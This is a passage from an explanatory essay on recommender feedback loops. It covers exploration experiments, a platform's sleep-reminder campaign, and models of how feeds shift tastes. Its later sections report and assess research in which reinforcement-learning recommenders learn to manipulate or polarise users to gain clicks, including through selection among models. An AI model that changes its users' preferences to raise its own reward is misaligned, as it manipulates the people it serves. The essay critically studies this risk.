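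Su and colleagues, most of them at Google, avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users. On a short-video platform with billions of users, they gave each group of users its own share of the videos, in proportion to the group's size. One group had the ordinary recommender, while the other had some places in the feed reserved for new videos and videos that few people had interacted with. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost its reserved place and had to compete with the other videos, and the researchers counted only what happened after that.

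In the group with reserved places, more than twice as many videos collected 100 further positive responses within a week. Over three months, 48% more videos passed 10,000 responses, and 54% more passed ten million. The gap also widened over time because creators in that group made more videos that attracted an audience.

The ordinary recommender seems to have overlooked many videos that people liked, just as the app overlooked B. But part of these videos' later success could come from the data loop, because the ranker may use the early responses a video received in the reserved places to rank it higher after it leaves them.

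A steady supply of new items may help in a similar way. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in a model where users' interests can also change.

### The sleep reminders

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms promoted videos in which 28 celebrities, at its request, told viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. The promotion unintentionally served as exploration for the platform's recommender system. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed its effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

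The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform assigned 10% of its users at random to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the score of the reminder videos for these users:

score = usual score + b

The bonus b didn't guarantee a place in the feed, and it stopped after one reminder appeared, so each user got at most one boosted video on a platform that serves a typical user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with a control group of 100,000. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

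The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use, but during the campaign the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Its night use remained higher after the campaign, by 6.9% in the first week and 3.6% in the eighth. Overall use remained just under 1% higher for six weeks, although several of those weekly estimates are only weakly distinguishable from chance.

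#### The case for existing demand

Luo and colleagues believe that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity-related content. Because these users rarely saw it, they had few chances to show that they wanted it. The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender adjusted what it showed them.

Their model explains why a brief boost might have a lasting effect. Let m be the share of such content in the feed, and θ the share that would suit the user best. New data move the system's estimate by ω(θ − m), where ω runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Since updating has costs, the platform changes the feed only if the move exceeds a threshold.

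With m = 0.2, θ = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1, ordinary data with ω = 0.1 would move the estimate by 0.04, which is too little to change the feed. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the share rises to 0.4, where it stays after the boost ends.

Several findings fit this account. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign showed no change in use. Across the treatment group, the mix of videos in the feed changed during the campaign and stayed changed for the next eight weeks. Games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the feed, and books, cars and rural life a smaller one. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. That is roughly what we would expect if the recommender had revised its estimates of these users' interests.

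#### Other explanations

The reminders might simply have been persuasive or novel. Luo and colleagues reply that effects from persuasion or novelty should fade once the videos are gone, and should not change the rest of the feed.

Advertising is a more serious rival. Seeing a favourite actor might have created a new appetite for celebrity content, in which case the system was responding to a change in taste. To test this, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

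videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

The second part rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the reminders had worked as advertising, it should have risen most in celebrity-related categories, because users would have become keener on those in particular. The researchers instead attribute the rise to the recommender getting better at picking individual videos within each category.

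Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't control, did not change. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the reminders made people fonder of the platform in general, though Luo and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule it out.

Their case has weak points. They expected the largest shifts towards celebrity content among people who had been seeing a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. Games also gained more than celebrity entertainment during the campaign (3.9% against 1.5%), which is odd if the system had mainly learned about a demand for celebrities. And staying up later could by itself change the daily mix of videos, since people may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, and the habit could outlast the campaign.

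The effect is also surprisingly large. If all of it came from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, a single video of under 30 seconds raised their night use by about 93%. Luo and colleagues could not look inside the recommender, so they inferred what it learned from the feeds it produced.

The randomised comparison is still good evidence that the campaign increased late-night use. Existing demand is a reasonable explanation, though the data don't rule out others. If that explanation is right, exploration corrected an estimate that was too low, as it does in the two-video app. This gave the platform a better estimate of what would keep people watching at night, even though the campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing.

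### When loops grow and when they settle

It is tempting to assume that a loop which feeds on itself must run out of control. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as thermostats whose output affects their next input, gives a more precise answer. Suppose an item has a lead in exposure, measured in percentage points, and each retraining changes it by the rule

next lead = k × current lead + c

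Here k is the fraction of the lead that carries over, and c is a constant push, such as a ranker's built-in preference for popular items. With no push and k at 1.2, a lead of 4 points grows to 4.8, then 5.8, and keeps growing until it reaches some limit, since no item can have more than 100% of the exposure. With no push and k at 0.5, the same lead shrinks to 2, then 1, and approaches zero. With k at 0.5 and a constant push of 4 points, the lead settles at 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 points. In the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, the concentration of sales likewise rose more slowly over the months and seemed to be levelling off.

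In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed loops in many kinds of automated decision and concluded that they can reduce a bias as well as preserve or strengthen it.

A feedback loop can settle and still produce a bad result. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a platform with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, a member of the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and a member of the second has a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. The newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share of users. The first group's expected share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. A model that trains on the remaining users will learn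 less and less about the first group, even though nobody's interests have changed.

They also describe a loop that drives creators away. In their example, a platform has 210 users and three creators, and creators tend to quit if they get less than about 10% of the exposure. The first creator suits 200 of the users best, the second suits the other ten best, and nobody much likes the third. If every user is shown their favourite, the second creator gets 10 of the 210 showings, under 5%, and probably quits. The ten users are then left with the first creator, and their satisfaction drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

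The platform could guarantee every creator 10% of the exposure, or 21 showings. That would keep the second creator, but it would also require 21 showings of the third. De Pasquale and colleagues find that a guarantee proportional to the number of users who would like the creator's work does better here. In the example, about 59 users would like the second creator's work and one would like the third's, so a guarantee that gave the second creator 21 showings would give the third less than one.

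To meet such a target over time, the ranker can add a bonus in proportion to the shortfall:

adjusted score = usual score + γ × (showings due by now − showings so far)

The bonus is zero when the creator is on schedule or ahead. If a creator is due 100 showings over ten days and has had 30 after five days, the shortfall is 20. With γ = 0.005 the bonus is 0.10, and it shrinks as the creator catches up. Engineers call this proportional control. Someone at the platform still has to choose the target.

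A more ambitious approach is to combine all of the platform's goals into a single objective and calculate the policy that best meets it over time. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines this approach for platforms where recommendations influence users' opinions. The calculation is safe only if the problem meets a certain mathematical condition. Otherwise, the optimal policy may let opinions become unstable, and in some cases no optimal policy exists.

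## When what is shown changes what people want

In a hypothetical example, a man using a video app clicks on 20 cooking videos and 20 football videos in January, then on 4 cooking videos and 36 football videos in June. Football has risen from half of his clicks to 90%, and there are at least three possible explanations.

A viewer clicked on cooking and football videos equally often in January, but mostly on football in June. Three different changes could have produced the same click log. His taste may have changed, so that he preferred football by June even though the app showed him 100 videos of each kind in both months. Or the app may have lowered its estimate of his interest in cooking after a chance run of football clicks in the spring. It then showed him only 20 cooking videos in June and 180 about football, and he still clicked on one in five of each, as he had in January. Or fewer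 cooking videos may have been available. In that case, the app's estimate of him stayed the same, but several popular cooks left the platform, so he saw 20 cooking videos and 180 about football in June.

Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, writes **p** for what a user really wants, which nobody observes directly, and **p̂** ("p-hat") for the system's estimate of it. Only the change of taste, which is a change in **p**, is a preference shift. A narrower record changes only **p̂**, and a narrower menu may leave both unchanged.

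A preference loop also requires the app to cause the shift and then learn from it. If the man came to love football because his daughter joined a team, the app didn't cause the shift.

### Telling the three stories apart

A log of everything the app showed him would help engineers tell whether his taste changed. If his click rate on cooking videos fell from 20% to 4%, it probably did. If the rate stayed at 20%, what the app showed him changed instead, and engineers could check the app's estimates and its stock of videos to find out why. Click rates can still mislead, because the app might have picked worse cooking videos in June. Showing him a small random sample of videos in both months would control for that.

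Researchers can also ask people directly what they like. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which people rate the same 52 items in seven surveys, so the ratings don't depend on a recommender's click log. Repeated ratings can show that a person's tastes have changed, but not that a feed changed them. Showing that requires a counterfactual, usually a comparison group that the platform randomly assigns to a different policy. Luo and colleagues had such a group for the sleep reminders, but still needed further evidence to argue that the recommender had adapted to existing tastes.

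Most logs fall well short of this. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) separates stated preferences, logged recommendations and clicks in six months of records from a mobile news app. The article a user clicked was among that day's recommendations 11.3% of the time, not far above the 9.1% predicted by a baseline built from the same day's articles. Many clicks came through other parts of the app. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, clicks were also concentrated in fewer categories than recommendations were, even when Park compared equal numbers of each. These users seem to have chosen more narrowly than the app recommended. But the app kept only the latest version of each person's stated preferences, so the records can't show whether those preferences had changed.

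Researchers sometimes treat a change in behaviour as a change in taste. *MEMOIR* (2026) compares the categories of products that Amazon customers reviewed in successive periods, finds large differences, and concludes that "preference evolution" is a dominant pattern. I don't think the data support this. Someone who buys headphones in March and a coat in October may want the same things all year. Suppose a person with equal and unchanging interest in ten categories buys one item per period. Nine times out of ten, two successive periods will have no category in common, which is the largest difference the measure can register.

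People can also discover a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns what she values from what she has consumed, and finds that more experience doesn't always help her learn. If every cooking video she watches is also funny, she can't tell whether she likes the cooking or the jokes. Discovering a taste and changing one are hard for an observer to tell apart, since in both cases a person starts asking for something new after seeing it.

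### What repetition does to liking

Repeated encounters can increase or decrease how much people like something, and psychologists have studied several ways this happens. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three of them into rules for simulated users.

Mere exposure pulls tastes towards whatever the app shows. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people repeatedly saw pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each extra showing raised the attractiveness of a shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Their rule is

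new taste = old taste + g × (item − old taste)

where g, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that each showing closes. Say a user's taste for sport is 0.2, a sports video sits at 1, and g is 0.1. One showing raises the taste to 0.28 and a second to 0.352. If the app keeps going, the taste approaches 1, however little the user cared for sport at the start.

Real people's preferences are harder to change than this. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, found that repetition raised ratings of neutral and mildly pleasant smells but left unpleasant and very pleasant ones unchanged. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, found that when an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the items around it appeared fewer times. In that experiment, the absolute number of showings had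 no significant effect. If the same is true of feeds, a video's share of the feed may matter more than the number of times it appears.

Repeated exposure can also reduce liking, through boredom. In an experiment in *Changing the Tune*, listeners' liking for music that expressed one emotion fell as they heard more of it, while their liking for music with a contrasting emotion did not. Yet *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* reports that liking rose with repetition, although its hypothesis was that people would tire of simpler music. The difference may come partly from method. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that studies of mere exposure usually show the items first and ask for ratings afterwards, while studies of fatigue ask for one judgement after another. The number of showings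 also matters. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten showings tend to produce a reliable rise in liking, but for some kinds of item the effect can reverse, especially after 30 or more.

Reinforcement, or operant conditioning, makes people repeat what has rewarded them. In the version by Curmei and colleagues, a user's taste moves towards an item that turns out better than expected and away from one that disappoints. The expectation is an average of past reactions, with recent ones counting most. When the simulated app kept showing its top pick, the user's taste swung back and forth. Early videos were better than expected, so interest grew. Expectations then rose to match, and a small disappointment began a decline that ended with almost no interest. Curmei and colleagues found no such swings in the psychological literature, so the rule may be wrong. The human evidence is also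 indirect. In a simulated shopping task, delivery costs and prices influenced which of two online shops people used, but people can choose the cheaper shop without any change of taste.

In adaptation, people's enjoyment returns to a personal baseline, whatever the app shows them. Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points over three days. Boredom would explain both results equally well, because neither shows low enjoyment rising back to a baseline.

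These effects can act together. Suppose the app shows only sport to the user with a taste of 0.2 for it, and adaptation pulls the taste back towards 0.2 as strongly as mere exposure pulls it towards 1. The taste settles halfway, at 0.6, and drifts back to 0.2 if the app stops showing sport. A preference loop can therefore produce a moderate shift that lasts only while the app keeps showing the same kind of content.

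### When interest runs away

Jiang and colleagues, whose finding about new items came up earlier, asked when a preference loop would have no such resting point. In their model, a user's interest in item *a* at time *t* is a number μₜ(*a*), positive if the user is interested and negative if not. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. After each showing,

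- a click changes the interest by +δ
- no click changes it by −δ

where δ depends on the item. With δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. At an interest of −1 it is about −0.005. Interest therefore moves away from zero in whichever direction it already leans. Starting from 1, it takes roughly 280 showings to reach 3, where the user clicks 95% of the time.

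To measure how far the user has moved, Jiang and colleagues use the distance from the starting point:

distance = √ Σ (μₜ(*a*) − μ₀(*a*))², summed over all items

If a user's interest in one item rises by 3 and their interest in another falls by 4, the distance from their starting interests is 5. The user's interests are "weakly degenerate" if this distance is certain to pass any given limit eventually, even if it later falls back. They are "strongly degenerate" if the distance grows without limit and stays large.

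Weak degeneracy is an easy condition to meet. If a user's interest nearly always moves back towards zero but has a small chance of moving further away at each step, it will eventually move away enough times in a row to pass any limit, though this might take longer than a human life. Strong degeneracy is more worrying, and it requires a steady average push outwards, like the one in the example.

Jiang and colleagues use this model to distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, terms that people often use interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as a growth or decline in a user's interest in something because of repeated exposure to it, and a filter bubble as a restriction in what the recommender selects. The woman with the motorcycle stunts was in a filter bubble if she would still have enjoyed the repair lesson. Someone who grows keener on a team with every match they watch on ordinary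 television is in an echo chamber, even though no recommender is involved. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites earlier work showing that variety across broad categories can hide narrowing within them, which can make filter bubbles hard to spot.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a recommender that showed a user five of 100 items on each of 5,000 turns. They compared a random recommender, two bandit algorithms, an "oracle" given the user's exact current interests, and an "optimal oracle" given which interests would grow fastest. With every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items.

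Greater accuracy made the user's interests shift faster. The optimal oracle shifted them fastest, followed by the ordinary oracle, the bandits and, far behind, the random recommender. This is a problem for engineers, who normally try to make predictions more accurate.

Adding a little random noise to the oracle's choices, to make it explore, sped up the change because this uncovered items whose appeal grew faster than that of its original choices. More noise slowed the change. Interests can drift without limit even when recommendations are random, because each item keeps being shown.

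A larger fixed stock slowed the change under the bandits and the random recommender but sped it up under both oracles, which had more fast-growing items to choose from. A stock that kept growing was better at slowing the change, since a recommender that keeps moving on to new items shows each one only a limited number of times. When the stock grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 turns, the change stopped under the random recommender and nearly stopped under the bandit that always tried new items first. The other bandit needed five new items every turn for a similar result. The change did not stop under either oracle at any rate of growth, because both could keep showing old favourites.

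Curmei and colleagues object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible. Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also hold on a scale with fixed ends, where a degenerate interest approaches one end instead of growing forever, which answers the mathematical part of the objection. But this doesn't show whether real people end up clicking on one kind of content nearly every time they see it, and boredom is a reason to doubt that they do. The simulation is better evidence about which designs would speed up degeneration than about how often it occurs.

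### Keeping tastes where they were

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from a different psychological idea, called biased assimilation. People move towards content they already like and away from content they already dislike. The model represents both the user's preference **p** and each item **q** as arrows of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is **p** · **q**, which we get by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. It runs from −1 to 1. After each showing,

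new **p** = **p** + η (**p** · **q**) **q**, rescaled to length 1

where the step size η (eta) sets how impressionable the user is.

Let the first coordinate stand for stunts and the second for bicycle repair. A user starts at (0.8, 0.6), the app shows a pure stunt video at (1, 0), and η is 0.5.

1. The affinity is 0.8, so the user moves by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the direction of stunts, to (1.2, 0.6). This arrow has length 1.342. Dividing by that gives (0.894, 0.447).
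2. The app shows another stunt video. The affinity is now 0.894, so the user moves by 0.447, to (1.342, 0.447). The length is 1.414, and rescaling gives (0.949, 0.316).

The user's affinity for stunts has risen from 0.8 to 0.949. Affinity for repair has almost halved, from 0.6 to 0.316, although the app never showed a repair video. It fell because the arrow's length is fixed, so strengthening one taste must weaken others. This assumption may fit a person with one free hour a day better than a person who has taken up a second hobby.

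In this model, a recommender can get high ratings with very little information about its users, because it can change their preferences to fit the items. If it repeatedly shows any item for which a user has even a slight positive affinity, the user ends up liking it. With the same step size, an affinity of 0.1 passes 0.9 after eight showings.

This process drives people towards two poles, for and against, when everyone gets the same item. If each user gets the available item closest to their tastes, people gather around many items, and the small differences between people with similar tastes disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". For example, if an app had only racing and repair videos about bicycles, people with varied cycling interests would become fans of one or the other.

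Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a different goal: keeping preferences stationary. The system would score each turn by **p**ₜ · **p**₀, the match between the user's current preference and the original one. Always showing the item closest to the user's preference fails by this measure, because the preference drifts all the way to that item. They instead mix items at random so that the items' effects on the preference cancel out.

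Suppose the app has the stunt video at (1, 0) and a video at (0.28, 0.96) that is mostly about repair. The user at (0.8, 0.6) has an affinity of 0.8 for each. If the app shows each half the time, the average push is

η × ½ × [0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.28, 0.96)] = η × (0.512, 0.384)

This points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.6), so after rescaling, the preference stays where it was on average. Each individual showing still shifts it one way or the other. The proof that preferences settle assumes that people become less impressionable over time.

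The drawback is that affinity stays near 0.8, whereas a feed of only stunts would push it towards 1. The method also needs suitable items on different sides of the user and knowledge of the user's original preference, **p**₀. If the system observes only reactions, it must infer **p**₀ from responses to items that are already changing the user's preference. Dean and Morgenstern prove that this is possible in principle when the items are varied enough and the reactions contain no noise. They leave the noisy case to future work.

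I am less sure that a recommender should aim to keep users' preferences unchanged. Under that goal, a user learning to love opera would count as a failure, and last year's feed may already have shaped the preferences the system starts with. Evidence that a preference shifted also doesn't settle whether the shift wronged anyone.

### What these models assume

In both models a user's reactions reveal their tastes. Jiang and colleagues list hidden interests as a main limitation of their work, because testing for degeneracy on a real platform would require a good proxy for those interests. Engagement and diversity, the usual measures of a healthy feed, may not help with such a test. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that deliberately kept pushing simulated users in whichever direction they had last moved. When tastes responded to exposure, it beat a standard method on both measures, so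 a platform that tracked only those two would have judged the pushing a success.

The models of Jiang and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern also treat users as separate from one another. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) instead models many users of one bandit algorithm, which assumes that their tastes are fixed even though its recommendations change them. The bandit can still learn what users want under certain conditions, but it can also misidentify their tastes, and it polarises users more when it explores less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) places users in a social network and lets them ignore some recommendations to protect their original preferences, which neither of the first two models allows.

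Finally, these models leave out events in users' lives away from their phones. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that preferences may also change without any recommendations. *HorizonBench* collects data on this by asking people about preferences linked to events they have planned, before and after the event is due. A model without such events would wrongly attribute the football clicks of the man whose daughter joined a team to the feed. A randomised comparison avoids this mistake because such events are, on average, equally common in both groups.

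Jiang and colleagues, Dean and Morgenstern, and Curmei and colleagues all worked out the consequences of their rules without fitting the rules to records of real users. Dean and colleagues surveyed such models and found that most of the work had gone into predicting and controlling the effects of recommenders. They called for more work on measuring those effects.

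## Would a system that plans ahead learn to change its users?

In the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern, users' tastes shift as a by-product of a recommender catering to them. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a system which optimises for future interactions as well as the current one will learn to shift tastes because doing so increases its reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* that the way for a social media algorithm to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes this passage and asks what evidence supports it.

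### The argument

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The system picks items to maximise its total reward over many turns.
2. What it shows changes what users want.
3. Some of the changed users would earn it more reward than the users it has now.
4. Training can discover the choices that bring those changes about.
5. Nothing in the reward counts against making them.

If all five conditions hold, we should expect the system to learn to change its users. Russell's wording leaves out the need for a long horizon. An ordinary ranker also maximises clicks, but it considers only the next click, and changing a user increases clicks later.

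Suppose an app can show a user items that match their tastes or items that provoke them. Matched items get 0.5 clicks a turn. Provocative items get 0.3 on the first turn and 0.8 on every later turn, because the first one changes what the user wants.

| Turns counted | Matched items | Provocative items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The user, the items and the reward for a click are the same in every row. Only the planning horizon differs, and a horizon of two turns is enough to change the system's choice.

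A discount factor has the same effect. If the app counts all future turns but discounts them by γ, the totals are

matched: 0.5 / (1 − γ)
provocative: 0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ)

Provocative items come out ahead whenever γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.9 the totals are again 5.0 and 7.5.

### Incentive, intention and effect

The ten-turn app has an incentive to change the user even before any training, because the change raises its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "present" when a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" by a learner that does it. A system can therefore have an incentive and never act on it.

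To say that a system intends an outcome is to make a claim about why it chose its action. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intention that doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car too. He would not light the fire if he could get the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

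Suppose the user of the ten-turn app were certain to change in the same way after a matched item. Opening with one would then earn 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 clicks, more than the 7.5 from the provocative opening. The app would drop the provocative opening, so by this definition it intended the change. A myopic app that plays stunts because they get the most clicks now would keep playing them however the viewer's tastes changed, so if the viewer comes to love stunts, that change is a side effect.

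Users can change even when a system has no incentive to change them, so we can't infer what the system learned to do from evidence that its users changed.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark decisions and rewards. In their diagram, one path runs

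recommendation → user's hidden interests → later clicks → reward

A user's interests are hidden because different interests can produce the same clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics.

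Recommendations can affect a system's reward by changing the user's interests, so changing those interests may increase the reward. When it does, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". They say a system "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its policy chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations never affected later interests.

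They then built a simulation in which tampering was possible. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, and keeps only a tally of the articles shown and clicked from each source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources.

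When a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles rises, up to a limit of 75%. Left-wing articles likewise make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing articles, while centrists do not react. This rule simplifies research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

An example with invented numbers shows how tampering can get more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by a fifth, so that four of them lift it from 40% to the limit of 75%. Thirty left-wing articles with no tampering would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would get 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9.

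Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward that will follow each possible choice in each situation and corrects the estimate after every response. With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly got what they already liked. The pattern recurred each time the researchers retrained the system and also appeared with four kinds of user absent from the training.

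This is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy without anyone asking for it. If recommendations did not affect interests, the second phase would only lose clicks.

A cruder policy, which picked at random for ten turns and then stuck with the best-performing source, had a similar total score. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this to mean that training led to tampering even though safer policies scored about as well. However, about three of the ten random picks would come from the opposing side. With the invented figures above, three are enough to raise a strong left user's chance from 40% to 69%. The crude policy may have scored well partly because it polarised people by accident, so we can't infer from the comparison how well a policy that didn't change its users would score.

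### The same incentive in myopic systems

Making each model myopic may not solve the problem if the company also selects among models. Suppose a company runs 20 myopic models, each with its own group of users, and after ten turns keeps the ones with the highest current click rates. Most models show matched items and get a click rate of 0.5. A few happened to show provocative items early in training, while their estimates were still poor, and now get 0.8. The company keeps those few, so it has selected the models that changed their users, even though no model's objective covered more than one turn.

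Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game. On each turn, a learner cooperates or defects. Defecting earns 0.5 more on the current turn, while cooperating earns 1 more on the next. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 per turn and always defecting earns −0.5, but a learner with a discount factor of zero should still defect every time. Defecting is the desired result in this test because it means the learner ignores the future.

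Myopic learners trained by a simple method almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, the learners often cooperated, especially in large populations. This happened even when learners were replaced after every turn. The researchers suggest that a learner cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so its latest score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

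Even without selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because a learner tends to repeat its actions, it mostly received the low reward for defecting twice in a row and the higher reward for cooperating twice in a row. Its estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current choice with that of the previous one.

They also built a toy news recommender. Its simulated users were designed to grow more interested in any topic it put at the top, and to come back more or less often depending on how much they liked that topic. When the researchers selected among 20 models, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests shifted sooner and further. Accurate models shift interests faster even without selection, so the researchers also compared models of equal accuracy. The selected models caused more change than the ordinary ones above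 60% accuracy, but less below it.

Ordinary product testing has a similar structure. If a company gives two rankers separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with more engagement, a ranker can win partly by changing its users in ways that raise engagement. But a few tests a year among a handful of candidates is much weaker selection than Krueger and colleagues simulated, and their result does not show whether it is strong enough to matter.

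### Four objections

#### Deployed systems often look only a short way ahead

One objection is that the system may not maximise reward over many turns. Ranking by predicted immediate engagement is common in the industry, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). Using reinforcement learning does not always make a system plan further ahead either. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to match the scores of an existing ranker, not to raise long-term reward.

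But recommender systems are starting to optimize over longer horizons. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a growing focus on keeping users over time. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Wang, Ryzner and colleagues describe a version of this that Pinterest has deployed on its home feed, search, related images and notifications. The ranker gets credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. In live tests, the number of sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%.

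Pinterest also tested a reward for engagement with images unlike any of the user's established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more such "use cases" rose by 0.18%. So at least one large company has directly rewarded a model for widening what people do on its product. The change may be welcome, and some of those people may have had the interest all along, but the test is strong evidence that some commercial systems have an incentive to change their users' behaviour.

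#### Effects on users are slow and noisy

If users change slowly, the system may never learn in training what caused the change. Suppose provocative items earn a reward of 0.3 per turn for the first 30 turns and 0.8 after that. They then beat matched items only if the app adds up rewards over more than 50 turns. With a discount factor of 0.9 they never do, because the user would have to change fully within eight turns for provocative items to come out ahead. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest raise a practical version of this objection, that whether a user returns is a sparse, delayed signal that is hard to trace to any one recommendation.

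The part of the objection about noise is weaker, because large platforms can average noise out over many users. If each showing changed a click rate of about 50% by only 0.3 percentage points, the difference would be twice its standard error in a comparison with roughly 220,000 users per group.

Delay is harder to overcome, but engineers have found ways to work around it. Pinterest engineers searched several weeks of records for behaviour on a single day that predicted whether a barely active user would become a regular one, as about 4% did. They then used such behaviour to design rewards. *Impatient Bandits* describes how Spotify researchers combine a prediction of brief engagement with a forecast of how strong a listener's future habit with an item will be. They believe that recommendations satisfy people in the long run partly by helping to form "item-level listening habits". Both methods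 let a system favour items associated with lasting changes in behaviour without waiting for those changes. But the Pinterest analysis was observational, so the rewarded behaviour may only identify users who would have returned anyway.

#### Simulated users are built to be changeable

Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the polarisation rule into their simulated users, and Krueger and colleagues state that their users shift by construction. These simulations therefore support the premise that training can discover a change in users that increases the system's reward, but they cannot support the premises that real users change in response to a feed and that the changed users yield more reward.

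In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) goes further by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr notes that the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

The psychological evidence partly supports the objection, since repetition seems to change mild preferences more than strong ones. However, even a small change can make up for a small early loss of clicks. In the worked example, the provocative items had to earn only 0.53 clicks a turn after the first, instead of 0.8, to win over ten turns.

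#### Annoyed users leave

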